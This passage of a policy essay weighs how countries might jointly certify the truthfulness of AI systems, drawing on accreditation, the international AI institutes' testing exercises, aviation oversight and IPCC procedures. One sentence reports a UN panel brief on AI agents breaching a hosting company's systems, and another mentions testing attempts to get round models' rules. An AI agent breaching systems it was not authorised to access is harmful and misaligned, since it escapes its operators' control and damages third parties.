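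Under one international standard, the careful answer passes everywhere and the developer needs only one version. But A may have a law against questioning its borders, and then the developer must break the law or fail the test. A's government could also lobby to change the answer. If the international body needs every member's consent, the most likely compromise is to drop the question. After enough compromises like this, the test would leave out the subjects on which governments are most likely to mislead people.

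Countries could instead share a core of questions with undisputed answers and each add a national annex. The core might cover whose army controls the valley and when the last ceasefire began, while the question of who owns the valley would go in the annexes. An answer that attributes each claim to the government making it might pass both annexes, because A's government does say that the valley is A's. If A insisted on a flat statement of ownership, the developer would need a special version for A, but the annex would have its own score, which other countries could ignore.

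| Arrangement | The border question | Expert ratings for one system in ten countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate national certificates | Each country requires its own answer | $3 million |
| One international standard | One answer, if governments can agree on it | $300,000 |
| Shared core with national annexes | Each annex handles it separately | $840,000 |

These figures assume that each certificate is based on 5,000 statements, 4,000 of them from the core, and that rating each statement costs $60, as before. They also assume that all ten countries speak the same language.

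Annexes are best for facts that differ between countries, such as tax rates and emergency numbers. If a law dictates an answer regardless of the evidence, the annex should label that answer a legal requirement, and it should not count towards truthfulness. Experts from several countries, not governments, should decide which facts are disputed. Otherwise a government could remove a massacre from the test by denying that it happened.

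### What accreditation can recognise

Makers of toys and electrical goods have the same problem with repeated testing, and a chain of recognition has reduced it. A laboratory tests the product, and a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, accredits the laboratory. Usually every four years, a team from other countries' accreditation bodies inspects the national body's records and watches its assessors at work. Bodies that pass can sign an arrangement to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent.

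Until recently there were two global recognition arrangements, both dating from 2000, according to ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered bodies that issue certificates, according to IAAC's *International and Regional Accreditation Cooperations*. The two have merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which began full operations on 1 January with a single recognition arrangement. ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, counts 156 accreditation bodies among the first members. The merger should suit a truthfulness certifier, which would both test systems, as a laboratory does, and issue certificates.

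UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes the principle of mutual recognition as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". In practice, governments can accept foreign test results and still make their own decisions. The United States and the European Union, for example, rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories but approve medicines separately.

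Accreditation covers a certifier's competence and method, but it doesn't settle disputed facts. If the method includes an answer key that lists the valley as A's, a competent certifier will mark the careful answer wrong every time. B could accept that A's certifier is excellent and still reject the certificate. Recognition would therefore work for the shared core but not for an annex that another country disputes.

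Accreditation bodies would also need an agreed truthfulness standard to assess certifiers against, and none exists. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that AI certification in general still needs a comprehensive set of internationally recognised documents. The AI Certification Working Group wanted governments, not the people in standards meetings, to choose society's objectives. For truthfulness, though, that role should not extend to deciding which claims are true.

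The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, goes further than mutual recognition. Its testing bodies review one another, and it forbids countries from repeating a test, so that they can't make approval more burdensome or political. A truthfulness scheme could adopt a similar ban for the core if it still allowed the random repeat checks that keep certifiers honest.

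The European Union would be a good place to try this, since its members already accept certificates from one another's notified bodies. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) urged the EU's AI Office to set up a clear accreditation scheme for evaluators of general-purpose AI. They had safety assessments in mind, but accredited evaluators would also be useful for assessing truthfulness.

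### One model, three laboratories

An international network of government AI institutes has tested whether different countries get the same results from the same model. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

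In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The members dropped "safety" from the name and concentrated on the science of measuring AI. That change could help a truthfulness scheme, which would need common methods more than a common view of catastrophic risk.

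In the network's pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute recorded a score of 89.9 percent and the American institute recorded 96.4 percent. The teams shared their code and traced the difference to how they had extracted answers and limited answer length (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

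They could not correct the other difference in the same way. A reading test included questions that the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would invent something. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American team had written more prescriptive instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two had used basic instructions, and neither approach was a mistake. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have earned a certificate only in the United States.

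Countries therefore can't safely recognise one another's scores until they have agreed on the instructions given to the model as well as the questions. For truthfulness, basic instructions are probably better, because few people carefully engineer a prompt before asking about something like their pension.

### Ten languages

The next exercise tested two models in ten languages on safeguards for privacy, crime and intellectual property, and on attempts to get round the models' rules. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. Hallucinations and gibberish were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, but the hallucination finding comes from reviewers' observations, and the exercise wasn't designed to measure factual accuracy.

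Human reviewers also found errors in the automated grades, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Reviewers working in the same language interpreted some answers differently, and Vij and colleagues add that some reviewers changed their own verdicts when they saw a prompt again. Literal translation also caused problems, such as English names left in prompts in other languages.

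These results make mutual recognition look more expensive. Countries can share questions, answer keys and software, but people who read each language have to rate the answers again. If the ten countries in the earlier example each spoke a different language and needed the full core test, the shared core would save nothing on ratings, and the bill would return to $3 million.

Smaller samples would reduce the cost. If certifiers tested 4,000 core statements in one language and 1,000 in each of the other nine, and every country still had an annex of 1,000, the ratings would cost $1.38 million. If the true error rate were 1 percent, certifiers could estimate it to within about 0.6 percentage points from 1,000 statements, which is enough to catch a system that does much worse in one language.

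The network has since tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in nine languages that compared two AI judges with human reviewers. The reviewers recorded separately whether each response was free of hallucinations, such as invented tool names. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks of its own. National annexes would need local contributions like these, because translated questions can miss what people in a country ask.

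In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to score all models by the same criteria and to check automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample. But the guidance does not cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Truthfulness tests are mostly of this kind, because a model that is able to admit ignorance may guess instead. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, which a certifier must do to decide whether to grant a certificate.

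The network could fill these gaps, but the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says its next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. The network doesn't certify models either, and in its account of the ten-language exercise, it warns readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether any system is fit for release.

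### Certifying countries instead of chatbots

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries' regulation of AI, not individual companies or models. Its main example is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to national authorities. If a country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. In shipping, ports can similarly detain or turn away ships from countries that break international rules.

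Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would check whether each country had adopted, and could enforce, agreed rules for advanced AI. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and might also stop exporting advanced chips to them. To strengthen the scheme, the organisation could require members to write the import ban into their own laws. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, which each government would prefer to leave to others. With the ban already in law, it would apply unless a government made the effort to stop it. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch and that one important country's departure could lead others to weaken or abandon it.

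The approach has a clear advantage for truthfulness, because international auditors wouldn't have to decide who owns the valley. They could check whether A's certifiers are independent, whether politicians can edit the answer key and whether developers can appeal. China's pre-release tests would fail such an audit, since they combine political obedience and accuracy in one pass mark. Auditors would also question CAISI's test for Chinese Communist Party narratives, because CAISI had no equivalent test for American narratives.

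But good procedures can still produce a wrong answer key, and false answers are easier to miss than plane crashes. The Financial Action Task Force, which audits countries' efforts against money laundering, partly addresses this problem by assessing both whether rules exist and whether they achieve 11 defined outcomes. Truthfulness auditors could likewise put core questions to a sample of the systems a country had certified, much as a national supervisor would check a single certifier.

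The import ban is a much worse fit for AI. Keeping out an airline that endangers its passengers may be reasonable, but a chatbot's mistake about a treaty's date is too minor to justify a trade war. A government could also use the ban to block foreign models whose answers it disliked. Since American and Chinese companies lead the industry, a ban on either country's AI would deprive users of many of the best models. Under a milder rule, certified countries would accept one another's core certificates and retest systems from everywhere else. Small developers would benefit most from avoiding repeat tests.

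### Wording that governments approve

Even with a core of undisputed questions, someone must decide which facts are undisputed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-known procedure for getting governments to accept scientific findings. Scientists write a long report and draft a summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line and must reach consensus on the wording, while the scientists make sure it stays consistent with the full report.

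A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to call it propaganda later. In 1995, after long arguments, delegates accepted that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. The adjective mattered because oil-exporting countries had accepted it too.

The procedure is slow, however, and a full round of reports takes five years or more. Requiring consensus also encourages omission. In 2014 governments removed figures showing emissions by countries' income group from one summary, though they remained in the full report. Under the same rule, A or B could keep an awkward sentence about the valley out of an approved text.

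Government delegates couldn't approve a whole truthfulness test this way. If they spent 15 minutes on each of 4,000 core answers, they would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. By then they would have seen all the secret questions, and any delegate could have passed them to a developer in their home country.

They could approve general rules instead. One rule might require an AI system, when asked about disputed territory, to state who controls it and attribute each claim to whoever makes it. That rule would cover hundreds of questions without revealing any of them. A would probably still object, but it would have to oppose a rule that helps it in disputes where another country holds the land.

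### The UN panel and the Manchester Compact

The UN also has a scientific panel for AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, and its 40 independent experts come from all regions, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, covers seven subject areas, including human rights, information and democracy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel released a brief on how OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

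The panel assesses evidence for governments and does not certify AI systems. It could usefully review how well truthfulness tests work, but it would struggle to judge disputed facts. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that even the panel's definition of AI is political, because it plays down the people who design and train the systems. The panel would face far more objections if it had to rule on a disputed border.

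Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. He warns that institutions lose authority when they fail to balance the two. Issuing certificates would make that balance harder for the UN panel, because refusing one would have a direct commercial cost for some member state's companies.

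Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

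The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. None of the four aims sets a standard for accurate answers, and the announcement doesn't propose a certifying body. The compact could still help if it committed governments to accept one another's independent evaluators, which would fit the third aim. A later agreement could extend that recognition to truthfulness tests.

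The G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will put international agreement ahead of its own AI legislation. A British law that could give a certifier legal powers will therefore probably have to wait.

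The United States may be the biggest obstacle to the compact. At the UN in September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition alone could block the compact.

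A smaller group could start without the G20, and Trager and colleagues also suggest beginning with a few countries if a broad agreement takes too long. Britain, Canada and Australia already work together in the network of institutes and share English as a main language, so they could recognise one another's core tests without rating most of the answers again. Canada would still need to test answers in French.
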